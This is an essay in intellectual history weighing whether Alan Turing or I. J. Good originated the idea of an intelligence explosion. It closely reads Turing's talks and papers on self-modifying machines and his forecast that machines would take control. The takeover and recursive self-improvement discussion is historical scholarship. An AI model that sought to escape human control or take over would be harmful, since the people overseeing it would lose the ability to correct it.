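# Turing, Good and the origin of the intelligence explosion idea

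## The question and the ideas it turns on

An intelligence explosion is the runaway growth in machine intelligence that would follow once machines could design machines better than themselves. The name comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who used it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and later writers usually start from him. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with setting out the basic argument, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with a paragraph from Good's paper. Some accounts trace the idea further back to Alan Turing, who worked with Good during the Second World War. They most often cite a radio talk from about 1951, in which Turing said he expected thinking machines to surpass human powers and at some stage take control. Both men wrote about machines more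 intelligent than people, but it is harder to settle whether they had the same idea, because a short quotation can fit more than one of several closely related ideas.

### The two men

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was a Cambridge mathematician. His 1936 paper, "On Computable Numbers", described an abstract machine that could carry out any computation if its memory held suitable coded instructions, which is the principle of the modern computer. *The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection of his writings edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland, outlines his later career. At Bletchley Park, the wartime centre of British codebreaking, Turing broke the German navy's Enigma cipher. In 1945 he joined the National Physical Laboratory in London to design an electronic computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), and in 1948 he moved to Manchester University as deputy director of its Computing Machine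 Laboratory. He died in June 1954, eleven years before Good's paper came out.

Irving John Good (1916–2009), a Londoner from a Polish Jewish family, earned a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and arrived at Bletchley Park in May 1941. He worked with Turing there for nearly two years, then joined the mathematician Max Newman's group, whose work led to the Colossus computer. After the war he taught at Manchester, where Newman had become professor, and in 1948 he returned to government codebreaking. He moved to the United States in 1967 and spent the rest of his career at Virginia Tech. Statisticians know him mainly for his work on Bayesian methods, which describe how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis.

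### Learning, self-modification and recursive self-improvement

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a report for IBM, Good defined learning for an organisation that has an aim and a procedure for pursuing it. The organisation learns if it modifies the procedure in response to experience in a way that tends to improve it. So a machine is a learning machine if experience and teaching have shaped its behaviour. Turing's "child machine", which a teacher would educate much like a child, is an example.

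Self-modification means that a program, which Turing called an "instruction table", changes its own instructions. A computer that keeps its instructions in memory can overwrite them the same way it overwrites anything else there. The change need not improve the program.

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself or builds a successor, and the improved version is better at making the next improvement.

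A program for playing draughts can have the first two properties without the last. Suppose it scores a position by adding up points: five for each piece by which it leads, three for each extra king, and one for each extra move open to it. After every game it applies a fixed rule. If it lost from positions that it had scored highly, it takes a tenth of a point off the weights that had pushed the score up, and if it won, it adds a tenth. It then overwrites the old weights, so that the instruction "multiply kings by 3" becomes "multiply kings by 2.9". After ten thousand games the program may well beat the person who wrote it. By Good's definition it has learned, and it has rewritten its own instructions thousands of times. But the rule that does the rewriting never changes, so the program gets no better at revising itself. Once it has found good weights for pieces, kings and moves, it cannot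 improve further. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good cited Arthur Samuel's draughts program among the learning programs that already used reinforcement, meaning the strengthening of whatever has worked.

Good also saw that a system could improve the way it learns. In the 1959 report he called the method by which a system modifies its procedure a procedure of "type II". Type II learning is the improvement of that method through experience, and he added "and so on", since a type III can be defined in the same way. In the draughts program, type II learning might mean trying out corrections of a fiftieth, a tenth and half a point, and keeping whichever makes the play improve fastest. Such a program gets better at improving its play, at least for a while, but the routine that compares the corrections stays fixed. Adding another level would let the program modify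 that routine, but the routine at the new top level would be fixed instead. The process becomes fully recursive when the improver can also improve itself. A program that can write a better program-writer than itself would meet that condition.

### When improvement becomes explosive

Even a recursive process need not explode. Suppose that a machine raises its own skill at design by one unit, the improved machine adds half a unit, the next adds a quarter, and so on. Every version improves on the last, but the total gain never reaches two units, however many steps follow. In general, if the first gain is one unit and each later gain is *r* times the one before it, with *r* between 0 and 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 1.5 instead, ten steps add about 113 units, and the tenth alone adds about 38. This second case resembles a supercritical chain reaction, in which each event sets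 off, on average, more than one further event, so the reaction grows without outside input. Even equal gains could produce an explosion if the first took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, because the whole endless series would fit into two years.

Good himself defined the word more loosely. In a note to the 1962 essay, he wrote that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Progress that fast could still level off. For example, he mentioned that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, could run into problems of organisation it couldn't overcome, as businesses and countries do when they grow too large. He found other explanations of the limits on human intelligence more acceptable, but the possibility shows why the claim that each machine builds a better one is separate from the claim that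 progress explodes.

Machine takeover, in which machines come to control human affairs, is a separate idea and can happen without an explosion. People might gradually hand over their decisions to machines that had learned to make them well but never designed anything. An explosion without a takeover is also conceivable. In the 1962 essay, Good wanted there eventually to be only one superhuman machine, controlled by the United Nations. Muehlhauser (2012) separates the two ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI. He lists Turing's 1951 talk under a potentially rapid transition to machine takeover, and the intelligence explosion under 1959, with Good's name.

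### Four elements

A text contains the idea of an intelligence explosion if it contains these four elements:

1. Machines exceed humans.
2. A machine works on the design of machines, or on its own program.
3. The result is better at that same work, so the step repeats.
4. The repetition makes progress explosive.

If machines never exceed humans, people remain the better designers and progress continues at roughly their pace. Good considered this case in 1962 and wrote that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with specially bred men and women. Machines would not drive that explosion. His later term "ultraintelligent machine" means a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, but an intelligence explosion strictly requires superiority only in designing machines.

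An intelligence explosion requires a machine that works on machines, because a machine may overtake humans by learning alone, without improving the design of machines. It could read everything, remember all of it and become wiser than its teachers while keeping the design its engineers gave it. The engineers would then have to build any better machine themselves.

The draughts program repeatedly changes its own instructions but gets no better at changing them. An author who says that machines will alter their own programs has described self-modification, but not recursive self-improvement, which also requires the altered machine to be better at making alterations.

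The halving series above has every element except explosive progress. However, a prediction of speed in an old text is not enough to show that its author had an intelligence explosion in mind. In 1962 Good expected future electronic parts to work about a million times as fast as a neuron, so an author might expect machines to overtake people quickly simply because circuits are faster than nerves. Speed counts towards an intelligence explosion only if it comes from the repetition, with better designers producing better designers.

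The early writers did not work from such a list, so a passage may state an element outright or only hint at it. Much of the disagreement about Turing is over how much one can fairly read into a hint.

### Which talk, and when

Three of Turing's talks are easy to mistake for one another. He gave the earliest to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947. Its subject was the ACE, the computer he was then designing. King's College, Cambridge, holds a copy of the typescript with Turing's own additions, catalogued as *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, a timeline of his life, places the lecture at Burlington House in London and calls it the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Copeland more cautiously calls it the "earliest known".

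The talk at the centre of the dispute is *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. Accounts that mention Turing's "1951 lecture" in connection with machines taking control are referring to this talk. According to Copeland's introduction to it, Turing gave it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service programme produced in Manchester, in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. Newman was a regular panellist, as were the philosopher Michael Polanyi and Peter Hilton, a younger mathematician who had also been at Bletchley Park. Turing argued against the claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you". The programme was named after the year it began but ran for several years, and Copeland dates the talk only to about 1951.

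The third talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, is firmly dated. The BBC broadcast it on 15 May 1951 and repeated it on 3 July. It was the second in a series of lectures called "Automatic Calculating Machines", whose other speakers included Newman and the computing pioneers Douglas Hartree, Maurice Wilkes and F. C. Williams. Turing mainly argued that it is not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains. Two of his radio talks therefore date from about 1951 and cover nearly the same subject, so "Turing (1951)" in a bibliography can mean either.

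The titles add to the confusion. *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), which is not the same work as "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", is a technical report that Turing wrote for the National Physical Laboratory on how one might educate a machine by rewards and punishments. "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?" is a 1952 discussion between Turing, Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing's best-known work on the subject, is an article in the journal *Mind* that proposed what people now call the Turing test. He also published an article on computer chess in 1953.

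Good's texts are fewer. Beside the term "intelligence explosion" in his 1965 paper, he cited three earlier pieces of his own: the 1962 essay, the 1959 IBM report, and a review of a book by Hartree, published in a statistical journal in 1951, the year of Turing's broadcasts. The table below uses the date of writing or delivery where the records give it, and otherwise the date of publication.

| Date | Author | Text | Occasion or form |
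|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February 1947 | Turing | Lecture on the ACE | London Mathematical Society |
| 1948 | Turing | *Intelligent Machinery* | Report, National Physical Laboratory |
| October 1950 (published) | Turing | *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* | Article in *Mind* |
| 1951 (published) | Good | Review of a book by Hartree | *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* |
| About 1951 | Turing | *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* | Radio talk, *The '51 Society* |
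| 15 May 1951 (broadcast) | Turing | *Can Digital Computers Think?* | BBC radio lecture |
| 1952 | Turing and three others | "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?" | Discussion |
| 1953 (published) | Turing | Article on chess | Article |
| 17 December 1958 | Good | *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* | Lecture at IBM; report dated 2 June 1959 |
| 1962 (published) | Good | *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* | Essay in *The Scientist Speculates* |
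| October 1962 to May 1964 | Good | *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* | Two talks, a draft of April 1963 and a revision; published 1965 |

### Three positions

Priority, the credit for being first with an idea, depends on what counts as being first as well as on dates. It can go to the first person to think of the idea, state it in public, publish it, argue for it or name it, or to the first person whose version others adopted.

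The case for crediting Turing is that he had the substance of the idea by about 1951, in the radio talk and the writings around it, and that Good, his wartime colleague, developed and named it. The case for crediting Good is that he was the first to argue that machines that can design machines would lead to an intelligence explosion, and that Turing had predicted something else. The case for crediting neither is that other authors, some of them science fiction writers, had the idea or its main parts before Good, and sometimes before Turing, or reached it independently.

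## What Turing's 1951 lecture says

In Turing's lecture "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", as printed in *Philosophia Mathematica* in 1996, a mechanic builds the machine and a schoolmaster teaches it. Turing expected such machines to overtake people and eventually take control, but he never described one designing another. He came closest to self-improvement when he suggested that a well-educated machine might investigate its own rule for making choices. He said this in the middle of the lecture and didn't connect it to his prediction about control.

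### The argument for a machine that learns

Turing began with mathematical logic. In theory, he said, a machine could check a proof in *Principia Mathematica*, a formal system for mathematics, or find out whether a given formula was provable or disprovable in it. If the formula was neither, the machine would run for ever without giving an answer. He thought this was not very different from how mathematicians behave, since they had worked on Fermat's last theorem for hundreds of years. Turing accepted the subtler difficulty raised by Gödel's theorem, that any such machine would fail to answer some questions a mathematician could answer. He replied that the machine would never be wrong unless it broke down, whereas mathematicians make mistakes. He thought they could not have the power to find entirely new methods without making mistakes.

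The machines Turing had in mind would therefore make mistakes too. He claimed that they could "simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely", that they would sometimes make new and interesting statements, and that their output would deserve about as much attention as a person's. He was claiming that machines could equal people, and did not say that they would surpass people until the lecture's last paragraph.

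Turing thought a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well in any range of tests but would reveal that it was a machine by making the same mistake over and over. He proposed instead to start with a comparatively simple machine and let experience transform it into a "much more elaborate" one. He meant that the machine would be educated, not that it would build its own successor, as the phrase might suggest out of context. He worried that a designer could cheat by arranging the experiences so that the machine's structure simply built itself up into a form the designer had intended, which would be almost as bad as hiding a man inside.

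To rule this out, Turing divided the work between two people. The schoolmaster teaches the machine but is not allowed to know in detail how it works. The mechanic who built the machine keeps it running but is not allowed to teach it. If he suspects a fault, he may return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons. This arrangement was only a check on the mechanic's honesty, and Turing did not plan to follow it in the experimental stages. The machine would learn English through a typewriter. Since it would have no hands or feet and no desire to smoke, it would spend most of its time on games such as chess, Go and possibly bridge.

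### Memory, indexes and choice

The machine's memory would be a chronological list of every statement made to it or by it, along with every move and card it had played. Such a list is hard to use by itself, so Turing added "indexes of experiences". One might be an alphabetical index of words, giving the times at which each had occurred so that the machine could look them up in the memory. Another might list patterns of pieces on a Go board.

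The indexes would multiply as the machine's education went on. Fairly late in that education, the memory might also record important parts of the machine's own configuration at each moment, so that the machine would begin to remember what its thoughts had been. Turing expected this to lead to "fruitful new forms of indexing". Features that stood out in the existing indexes might also suggest new kinds of index. Turing didn't say who would create these, but he probably meant the machine, since the mechanic isn't allowed to teach and the schoolmaster isn't allowed to know the machine's inner workings.

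To decide what to do next, the machine looks up the features of its present situation in the indexes, finds what it did in similar situations and how that turned out, and chooses accordingly. Suppose that in a game of chess it is a piece ahead, its king is exposed, and it can exchange queens. In its past games, exchanging queens turned out well five times and badly twice when it was a piece ahead, but well once and badly three times when its king was exposed. Turing suggested that when the evidence conflicts, a crude rule would do at first, such as taking the option with the most votes. Here the vote is six to five for the exchange.

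### The machine investigates its own rule

Turing expected the voting rule to become less crude. At a "very late stage of education", he said, the machine would probably have used some kind of index to investigate how to choose when the evidence conflicts, and might arrive at a highly sophisticated rule. In the chess example, the machine might review its games and find that the record for exposed kings had predicted results much better. If it gave those votes double weight, the count would become seven for the exchange and eight against, and it would keep its queen.

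This meets the second of the four elements, because the machine works on its own program. It also goes further than the draughts program, which corrects its weights by a fixed rule. Turing's machine learns by using past outcomes to make present choices, and it investigates the rule that governs how it does this. If it improves that rule, it improves how it learns, which Good called type II learning in 1959.

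The third element requires the improved machine to be better at making the next improvement. One could argue for this from Turing's ideas. Investigating a rule involves choosing what to examine next, and if the machine makes those choices by the same rule, a better rule would make it a better investigator. However, Turing did not draw this conclusion. In his next sentence, he said that the crude rules would probably be "reasonably satisfactory" by themselves, so the machine could make progress despite their crudeness. He compared this to how engineers sometimes solve a problem by looking only at something superficial, such as whether a quantity rises or falls when they change one variable. If crude rules are nearly good enough, refining them cannot be what drives the machine's progress, let alone what makes it explosive. The passage therefore contains the second element, at most a hint of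 the third, and nothing of the fourth, and it doesn't mention machines exceeding humans.

### Pleasure, pain and chance

The machine also needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Turing proposed that the schoolmaster judge them at first by pressing one of two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would later learn to treat other conditions as desirable or undesirable because they had regularly accompanied one of the keys. For example, it might learn to recognise certain expressions of anger as so ominous that the schoolmaster no longer needed to "apply the cane".

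His last suggestion was a random element. Each machine would have a tape with a random series of 0s and 1s in equal quantities, and would use these figures in making its choices, so that its experiences would not completely determine its behaviour. An experimenter could then steer a machine by faking some of the choices. Turing imagined someone insisting on a particular choice at ten places. If each choice has two options, a random tape gives the wanted one half the time, and the chance that it gives all ten is

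(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

Among 1,024 machines with unfaked tapes, then, about one would make the same ten choices by luck and develop as far as the machine with the faked tape. Turing put the figure at one in 1,024 "or more", presumably because other series of choices might turn out equally well. He admitted that he could not state this accurately, since "degree of development" is subjective and the machine with the faked tape might also have been lucky in its other choices.

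Ten good interventions achieve about as much as raising a thousand machines and keeping the best, and twenty would achieve about as much as raising a million. In Turing's lecture, an experimenter makes these interventions. A machine that could make them in the development of other machines, and that produced machines better at intervening than itself, would come close to what Good described.

### The last paragraph

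Turing discussed the consequences of building such machines only at the end of the lecture. He assumed "for the sake of argument" that they were a genuine possibility, and predicted great opposition, including from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought the intellectuals would probably be wrong about losing their jobs, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

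His reason was that once "the machine thinking method had started", "it would not take long to outstrip ...". This states the first element outright, since the machines exceed humans. Turing also said that they would do so quickly, but he didn't say why in this passage. He had already said that well-chosen experiences would speed up a machine's education, and a machine that learns fast will overtake people whether or not it gets any better at learning. This is a simpler cause than the feedback loop that someone who knows Good's argument will easily read into the passage. The word "method" might just allow that reading, if it means a process with its own momentum.

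Suppose that, on a made-up scale, the best human scores 100 and two machines start at 10. The first gains a steady 30 points a year from its lessons. The second improves itself, and because each version is better at this work than the last, its score doubles every year. The steady learner draws level with the human after three years and the self-improver a few months later, so anyone who stopped watching once both had overtaken the human would judge the steady learner to be faster. After ten years, the steady learner has reached 310 and the self-improver 10,240.

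Turing added that there would be "no question of the machines dying". When people die, much of what they have learned is lost and their successors have to start again from the beginning, whereas a machine could keep adding to its memory and indexes indefinitely. This is a good reason to expect machines to get ahead of people. But knowledge can accumulate this way without the rate of learning increasing, since a machine need not learn more in its hundredth year of study than in its tenth.

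Turing came closest to describing a loop when he spoke of machines that "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". If a sharper machine makes more instructive remarks, its partner becomes sharper in turn and has more to offer back. This feedback hints at the third element. But the machines improve one another by talking, as scholars do, and they don't work on anyone's design. Turing also gave no reason to think that each round of conversation would add more than the one before, and scholars have conversed in this way for centuries without causing an intelligence explosion.

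Turing concluded that "at some stage therefore" people should expect the machines to take control, in the way that Samuel Butler mentions in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). He based this on what he had just said, that the machines would surpass people, would not die and could learn from each other. None of these claims involves machines that build machines. Turing said the machines would "not take long" to surpass people, but he said only that they would take control "at some stage". Muehlhauser therefore overstates the speed Turing predicted when he lists the talk under a potentially rapid transition to machine takeover.

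The wording of this paragraph differs slightly between editions. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes it from Copeland's *The Essential Turing*, where the intellectuals would be busy "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", and in that way keeping their intelligence up to the machines' standard. The 1996 text lacks the part about understanding, and so the idea that people would find the machines hard to follow. It has the intellectuals busy "in trying, say, to keep one's intelligence up" to that standard. The stray "say" suggests that someone skipped from one "trying" to the next while copying, though this is a guess. The sentences about outstripping, dying, conversing and taking control are the same in both, so the four elements appear in either edition.

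### The May 1951 broadcast

Turing also spoke about machines surpassing people in "Can Digital Computers Think?", broadcast on 15 May 1951. Copeland, in his introduction to the script, counts it as the second talk in its series. It was the third, after Hartree's on 5 May and Newman's on 8 May, according to the dates in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004), a study of the BBC's transcripts.

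Turing argued that a digital computer can take the place of any rival design of calculating machine, so if brains are a sort of machine, a computer with a suitable program will behave like a brain. It follows that a better thinker may need only a better program, and that a machine that could write programs might then improve itself without help from engineers. Turing did not draw this conclusion. He said only that the process of programming a machine to think "should bear a close relation to that of teaching". He did argue that a machine could originate something, because people who give it orders need not know what the consequences will be, but this does not imply that it could improve itself.

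Other speakers in the series came closer to discussing machines that work on programs. Hartree explained that a computer can modify its own instructions during a calculation, but warned listeners not to conclude that it was thinking for itself, since a programmer had to work out every modification beforehand. Newman was less sure, and thought there was some justification for calling this an ability to learn from results. On 5 June Wilkes said that some programming tasks that seemed to need human intelligence could really "be done according to a set of rules", which Jones takes as part of Wilkes's effort to mechanise programming. Self-modification was thus familiar enough in May 1951 for two of Turing's colleagues to explain it on the radio, but neither draws any conclusion about runaway progress in the passages Jones quotes.

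In May, Turing was more guarded about machines surpassing people than he was in the other talk. If a machine could think, he said, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", people should "as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the theoretical possibility of the pig or the rat superseding humanity, which he said no one worries about because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, and that if it came at all it would "almost certainly be within the next millennium". Gonçalves observes that Turing's point was that machines would not evolve on the timescale of animals.

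In May, Turing estimated that machines might surpass people "within the next millennium". This is consistent with "it would not take long" in the other talk, where he was estimating how long they would need once machine thinking had begun. He also said in the broadcast that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that one could hardly tell it from a man. If he had believed that machines at about the human level would rapidly build better ones, he might have expected them to surpass people soon afterwards, yet the only limit he gave for that was a thousand years. This is only weak evidence that he didn't have a runaway process in mind, because something that happens within a millennium may also happen within fifty years. Still, nothing in the broadcast suggests that he did. It contains only the first of the four elements, which he presented as a possibility.

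### How seriously Turing meant it

Turing joked a good deal in both talks, and scholars disagree about how much of his forecast he believed. This matters for whether he predicted a machine takeover, but has little bearing on whether he described an intelligence explosion, because even if he meant the last paragraph seriously, it doesn't mention machines designing other machines.

Copeland treated the forecasts lightly. He called the lecture's closing vision "now hackneyed", added that the May broadcast had more of the same, and commented, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff" (quoted in Gonçalves). But "now hackneyed" refers to later writers' use of the image, and doesn't show that Turing meant it as a joke in 1951, when fewer people had heard it.

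The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argued in 2015 that Turing was following Butler in making fun of people's fear of machines out of control. She called his response "gentle mockery", but found "a serious edge" in his remark that people should feel greatly humbled, a lesson she thought he almost welcomed. The texts give her reading some support. Turing reassured intellectuals worried about their jobs that they would be fully occupied keeping up with the machines, and the only source he cited for the takeover was Butler's satirical novel.

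Gonçalves agrees that Turing was being ironic but thinks he used irony to make a serious point. He reads the forecasts as satire aimed at intellectuals in positions of power, whom Turing hoped machines would one day surpass. He argues that irony let Turing present strange and shocking ideas to an unreceptive audience. His main evidence is that he finds the same argument in Turing's writings and public remarks for every year from 1947 to 1951. In June 1949, Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He added that a machine's sonnet would be better appreciated by another machine. The *British Medical Journal* responded that he probably did not mean this "to be taken too seriously", so people disagreed about his tone before either of the 1951 talks. Gonçalves also cites Denis Williams,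 a fellow mathematician at King's College, who remembered that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled".

The repetition is good evidence that Turing seriously expected machines to rival people. It is weaker evidence that he seriously expected them to take over, because he could have firmly believed that machines would become very intelligent and still have been joking when he said they would rule. Gonçalves holds that Turing wanted to humble powerful intellectuals more than the human race as a whole. The lines about jobs fit this view well, but the May broadcast casts some doubt on it, because Turing says there that people would feel humbled "as a species".

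Hearing Turing's delivery might help, but Jones reports that no sound recording of the May series survives. Jones found only one review of Turing's talk, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's magazine *The Listener*, and it helps little. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine, but he said this was because it misused words, not because it frightened him.

The best witness to how Turing sounded is his friend Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician, whom Copeland quotes in his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper in *Mind*. Gandy remembered Turing reading passages of the paper aloud, "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle", which seems to favour the lighter readings. He also called the paper "propaganda", and said Turing wrote it to persuade people that computers could behave in ways that people would have to count as intelligent. So Turing could giggle over a passage and still want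 his readers to believe it. Gandy was remembering the article, not the radio talks, so his evidence about the talks is indirect.

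## The case for Turing from his other writings

The strongest case for Turing rests on his texts from 1947, 1948 and 1950, which discuss machines that change their own programs at more length than either of his 1951 talks. In them he expected computers to take over the work of programmers, described a program that rewrites itself until nobody would recognise it, and asked whether ideas in a machine could multiply like neutrons in an atomic pile. A reader who knows Good's argument can piece most of it together from these passages, but Turing did not do so himself. In 1947 he also warned his audience not to expect machines to write much of their own programming.

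### A better machine as a better program

Turing set out the design of the ACE in "Proposed Electronic Calculator", a report he probably wrote between October and December 1945. It contains his earliest surviving remarks on machine intelligence, which Copeland quotes. Turing told his readers to treat the ACE as having no intelligence, but he saw "indications" that it could "display intelligence at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes". He thought it could then probably play very good chess.

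Turing went further in a letter to W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines). Copeland dates the letter to about 1946. Turing told Ashby that he was more interested in modelling the brain than in practical computing, and that he hoped to make the ACE "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them". Ashby was thinking of building a special machine for such experiments. Turing advised him to use the ACE instead, because it could imitate any other machine if it stored suitable instructions. A brain might learn by growing new connections between its nerve cells, whereas only the stored instructions would change in the ACE.

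In 1948 Turing named two ways of changing a machine. "Screwdriver interference" replaces its parts, and "paper interference" merely gives it information that alters its behaviour. He thought paper interference could be as useful as screwdriver interference on a universal machine, which is one that can imitate any other.

On a universal computer, a new program in effect produces a new machine, though its speed and memory stay the same. This answers one objection to the case for Turing, that his machines only alter programs, whereas Good's machines design new machines.

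### Programmers who work themselves out of a job

In his lecture of February 1947, Turing divided the people who would work with the ACE into servants and masters. The servants would feed it punched cards, collect its data and repair its faults. The masters would write its instruction tables, "thinking up deeper and deeper ways of using it". He expected the machine to take over both kinds of work in time. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. The masters could be replaced too, because "as soon as any technique becomes at all stereotyped", instruction tables can be devised that let the computer carry it out by itself.

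This is good evidence that Turing expected machines to write programs. The masters' job is to write instruction tables, and he set no limit on how much of that job the machine would take over.

A machine can take over some of its masters' work, and even apply it to itself, without starting a process that continues. The ACE offers an example, though Turing did not use it. The machine stored its instructions as pulses travelling down tubes of mercury, and it lost time whenever it had to wait for an instruction to reach the end of a tube. To avoid this, the programmers placed each instruction so that it would emerge just when the machine needed it, which Copeland says made for "difficult and untidy programming". Once they had settled the rules for placing instructions, they could have written a program to do it. The machine could then have used that program to speed up the program itself, but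 only once, because after the first run every instruction would already be in its best place.

Turing also imagined the masters refusing to give up their jobs, surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made "dangerous suggestions". He called this "a very real danger". The joke makes sense only if the machine depends on the masters to hand over each technique. Once a machine could find and improve techniques by itself, their refusal would not matter.

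### Tables altered out of all recognition

Later in the lecture Turing took up the claim that computers can only do what people tell them to do. He had already described a routine way for a machine to change its own program. To find 1/4, for instance, the ACE might start with a guess of 0.2. Four times 0.2 is 0.8, which is 0.2 short of 1, so the machine raises its guess by a fifth, to 0.24. The shortfall is then 0.04, and after another round 0.0016, each the square of the one before. The machine repeats the same cycle of instructions until the shortfall is small enough, and then it has to leave the cycle. Turing's solution was to have it calculate a number that is 0 while the shortfall is too large and 1 afterwards, and add this number to one of its own instructions. Adding 1 turns the instruction into a different one, and the machine leaves the cycle, having changed its program exactly as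 the programmer planned.

Turing's answer to the claim was much bolder. He asked the audience to suppose that a machine's initial instruction tables could modify themselves if good reason arose. After a time the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition" and still be doing worthwhile calculations. They might even be producing the results originally wanted, but "in a much more efficient manner". Nobody would have foreseen this progress when the machine started. Turing compared the machine to a pupil who builds on his master's lessons and adds "much more by his own work", and said he would feel obliged to call it intelligent.

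Turing's statement that the tables might modify "those tables" helps his defenders, because it seems to allow the part that does the rewriting to be rewritten too, perhaps for the better. The draughts program described earlier could not change the rule it used to correct itself. However, the only gain Turing mentioned was in the calculations that people had asked for. A program could cut the time for such a calculation from an hour to ten minutes without getting any better at finding further savings.

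Turing thought that experiments of this kind could begin once machines had enough memory. He estimated the human brain's capacity at about ten thousand million binary digits, but hoped for real progress with "a few million", especially in a limited field such as chess. The ACE's mercury tubes would hold about 200,000, which he compared with the memory of a minnow.

Turing also told his audience twice not to expect too much. Copeland's introduction quotes his remark that letting a machine alter its own instructions "provides the mechanism" for learning from experience. Turing's sentence continues, "but this of course does not get us very far". Near the end of the lecture, he compared training a mathematician with putting instruction tables into a machine. He concluded that people should not expect a machine to build up many tables on its own, because "no man adds very much to the body of knowledge"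 and he saw no reason to expect more of a machine.

A defender can reasonably reply that Turing was asking for fair treatment of early machines, not setting a limit on later ones, since he was discussing how to test a machine's IQ. But when he considered how much programming a machine would do by itself, he said it would do little because it would resemble a person. An intelligence explosion depends on machines that add far more than people do.

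### The search for programs in the 1948 report

In *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing called talk of a machine modifying itself "a nonsensical form of phraseology", though a convenient one. By his definition, a machine consists of the complete set of rules for what it does next in every possible state, and that set cannot change. One can speak of self-modification only after dividing a machine's operations into normal and self-modifying ones. In the ACE, the natural choice was to count any operation that altered the stored instruction tables as self-modifying.

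Turing worked through one such system on paper, which he called a "P-type" machine. Its table of behaviour began with most entries blank. Whenever the machine reached a blank, it chose at random and entered its choice tentatively. A pleasure signal made all the tentative entries permanent, and a pain signal cancelled them. The machine therefore changed its own organisation, but the rule for keeping or cancelling entries never changed, and the signals came from a teacher.

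Turing had also hoped to find a more cumulative kind of learning, "the incorporation of old routines into new". A machine that had been taught to add might reuse its adding routine when it was later taught to multiply by repeated addition, which would make the second lesson easier. He worked out how this might happen but could not experiment on a large enough scale to observe it. The idea comes closer to compounding than anything in the 1947 lecture, but a machine that learns multiplication faster because it can already add is not necessarily finding better ways to learn.

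The most important part of the report for this case is its account of search. Turing suggested that a great variety of problems could take the form "Find a number *n* such that …". One of his examples was finding a way to calculate a function on a given computer, to a given accuracy and within a given time. The solution is a program, and since every program can be assigned a number, a machine could write a program to specification by searching for its number.

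Turing knew that the machine could not simply try every number. The right number would normally lie between 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹. Elsewhere in the report he estimated that no real machine could take more than about 10²⁰ steps, assuming that light had to travel at least a centimetre between steps and that nobody would wait more than a hundred years. He therefore proposed to build a system of logic into the machine and have it search through proofs until one yielded a solution. He expected further research on machine intelligence to be largely concerned with searches of this kind.

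One more step would have made Turing's scheme recursive. A program that searches for programs is itself a program, so the machine could be set to look for a better search program. If the new program found a still better one, and did so more quickly, the process would repeat. Nothing in Turing's scheme rules this out, but his example was a program for calculating a function, and he did not mention applying the search to itself.

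He went on to argue that research is mainly a collective activity. He wrote that an isolated man develops no intellectual power, and that a person has to absorb other people's techniques for about twenty years, after which he may make "a very few discoveries" and pass them on. Turing called this process, which the human community carries out as a whole, the "cultural search". He also foresaw a machine that would need no more outside interference once its behaviour followed from sufficiently general principles, and said that it would then have "grown up". But growing up in this sense means becoming independent, as children do, and does not imply that the machine would design its successors.

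### Machines that help to write their own programs

The plainest statement of self-improvement in any of these texts comes from Turing's 1950 paper in *Mind*. One of the claims he answered there was that a machine could never "be the subject of its own thought". He replied that a machine could help write its own programs or predict the effect of changes to its own structure. By observing the results of its behaviour, it could modify its programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

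The machine now improves deliberately, by observing how well it achieves a purpose and revising its program accordingly. If the purpose were to write better programs, the result would be recursive self-improvement. But Turing did not specify the purpose, and the draughts program also fits his description, since it revises its weights to win more games. He also remarked that a machine can predict the effect of altering its structure, which the draughts program does not do. His remark suggests a machine that could compare possible redesigns of itself before trying them.

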